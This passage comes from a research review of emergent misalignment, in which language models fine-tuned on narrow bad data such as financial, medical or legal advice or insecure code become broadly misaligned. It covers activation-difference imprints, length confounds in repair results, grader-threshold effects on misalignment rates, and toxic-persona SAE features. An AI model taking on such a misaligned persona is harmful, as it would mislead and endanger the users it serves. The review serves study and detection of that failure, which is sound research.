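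To avoid relying on their own interpretation, Minder's group gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had been trained to do. The agent identified at least the broad objective 91% of the time when it had the activation differences and could ask the model five questions, compared with 39% when it could ask 50 questions but didn't have the differences. Only six of the 33 models were emergently misaligned, and most of the others had learned false facts. For three of the six misaligned models, the agent could tell from the differences alone that the training data or the behaviour was bad.

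They also tested whether the imprint helps the model fit its training data. They replaced the fine-tuned model's component along δ with the original model's and left everything else alone:

h′ = h + ((h₀ − h) · δ̂) δ̂

Here h₀ is the original model's activation and δ̂ is δ scaled to length 1. The intervention made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. It also made two of the three models better at predicting ordinary web text, which is consistent with overfitting. The control was unusually good because it used differences between activations at random points in chats instead of random vectors, and these had almost no effect. But the test used models trained on false facts, so it is only indirect evidence of what the imprint does in misaligned models.

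This imprint matters most for studies that look for misalignment by subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, because part of the difference will represent the training topic, such as medicine or finance. It matters less for a mean difference between misaligned and aligned answers from the same model, since an imprint that is constant across answers cancels out. In comparisons between datasets, different topics should make two directions look less alike than the underlying misalignment is, while a shared advice format should make them look more alike.

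The best reply to this concern also comes from Minder and colleagues, who retrained the medical, financial and sports models with unrelated chat data mixed in. Mixing weakened the imprint but didn't remove it. Misalignment fell slightly for some datasets but persisted, with similar coherence, and the choice of dataset made much more difference than the mixing did. Emergent misalignment is therefore not just a side effect of training on a single topic. The mixed models would also be better for the experiments on directions. If the medical and financial directions still agreed in these models, a shared imprint of the training data would be a less likely explanation.

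### Answer length and unstable signatures

*An Emergent Mirage*, by Rao and colleagues, questions how robust emergent misalignment is. In their cycles of bad, good and then bad financial advice, 40 good examples at first seemed to repair the model almost completely and to protect it from the second round of bad advice.

However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao's group matched their lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the repaired model again. The model may have learned to write long answers, which happen to be more careful, or the longer answers may have given it more text to learn from. Either way, a claim about reversing misalignment had depended on answer length, an incidental property of the data.

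Answer length could also confound other results. OpenAI repaired its insecure-code model with about 120 good examples, a result worth checking with answers of equal length. If a model has learned to give short, reckless answers, ablating a misalignment direction could remove its habit of being brief.

The paper's other negative result has less bearing on directions and latents. Rao and colleagues found that the size of the training updates didn't consistently change when the model's behaviour did, and neither did the rotation of the adapter's weights. The adapter's path oscillated whether the model was becoming better or worse, and the swings grew in later rounds. They conclude that the evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment is limited. But they examined only weights and gradients, not activation directions or SAE latents. Unstable weights don't rule out a stable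 activation direction, because different weight changes can produce the same activations in later layers.

They also don't deny that emergent misalignment exists. Soligo's group calls it robust because several new datasets produce it more consistently than insecure code did. That is reasonable evidence that it isn't a fluke of one dataset, but it doesn't rule out an effect of length, because the misalignment could still depend on a property all the datasets share. The evidence on length comes from one model and mostly from financial advice, although the group saw similar trends with medical advice.

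### How much the scores can support

Nearly every result here, on both sides of the dispute, depends on a grader model's score, and Gupta and colleagues show that the measured rate of misalignment can change with how the score threshold is applied. They rescored one set of answers from a model trained on bad legal advice, using the same grader throughout. The rate was 42.0% if a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned and 26.9% if it didn't. Graders often give round scores, so many answers score exactly 30.

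They recommend replacing the grader's single most likely number with an average weighted by its probabilities. If the grader gives 30 a probability of 0.6 and 20 a probability of 0.4, the score is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26. Such averages rarely fall exactly on a threshold, and the legal model's rate was 32.7% under both rules. Averaging doesn't remove differences between graders. With the same answers and threshold, switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised the rate for the model trained on unpopular aesthetic tastes from 3.7% to 8.0%.

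The standard scoring may also count the wrong responses. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B appeared emergently misaligned after fine-tuning on several harmless, real-world datasets. A reading of the answers showed that this scoring had included kinds of response that weren't emergent. Low rates are therefore even less informative, though some of the apparent misalignment from harmless data isn't real.

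Differences in scores between graders are less of a problem for comparisons within one study. The Olmo ablation used the same scoring for all three conditions, and no plausible threshold effect would explain why ablating one direction reduced misalignment while ablating another more than tripled it.

Gupta's group also distinguishes evidence that a behaviour occurs, evidence of its downstream effects and evidence of its cause. Claims about cause need an intervention and a test of rival explanations. By this standard, ablating a shared direction and seeing misalignment disappear is stronger evidence than a correlation with distance or a cosine between two vectors. The same standard applies to results for and against a universal direction. The group also warns that SAEs may recover statistical regularities in activations that the model doesn't use, a concern that steering with a latent only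 partly addresses.

One objection to such standards is that waiting for strong evidence could delay action on a serious risk. Gupta and colleagues accept that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring and further investigation. They object only to presenting such evidence as settled.

### Toxic features close to the training data

A universal persona and dependence on data can be compatible explanations. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) predicts which training data will be harmful from how close it lies to toxic SAE features. Its explanation is based on superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions, so strengthening one feature also affects its neighbours.

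The size of this effect follows from the cosine. If training pushes activations a distance a along a unit direction u, the component along another unit direction t changes by

a × cos(u, t)

In GPT-4o, the sarcastic-advice latent #89 has a cosine of 0.20 with the toxic persona latent, so moving activations 5 units along #89 also moves them 1 unit towards the toxic persona. Latent #55, for sarcasm in fiction, has a cosine of only 0.02, so the same change along it moves them 0.1 units towards the toxic persona. Data that strengthens features close to toxic ones should therefore be more dangerous than equally wrong data that strengthens distant ones.

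On this account, the toxic features exist before fine-tuning, as the SAE studies found, and the data determines how strongly training activates them. Closeness to toxic features would help explain which datasets make a model misaligned at all, while the distance measure of Li and colleagues compares the training data with test prompts to predict where a misaligned model will misbehave. Both could hold in the same model.

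Openly harmful text will activate features near toxic ones, so measuring closeness might do little more than detect such text. The extreme-sports data can test this. It was the most openly harmful dataset, but it caused less misalignment than medical or financial advice in Drake and Eberstadt's fully fine-tuned models, so a useful measure should rank it below them. Insecure code offers another test. If its features lie close to toxic ones in GPT-4o but far from them in Qwen2.5, that would help explain why the same 6,000 examples misalign one model and barely affect the other.
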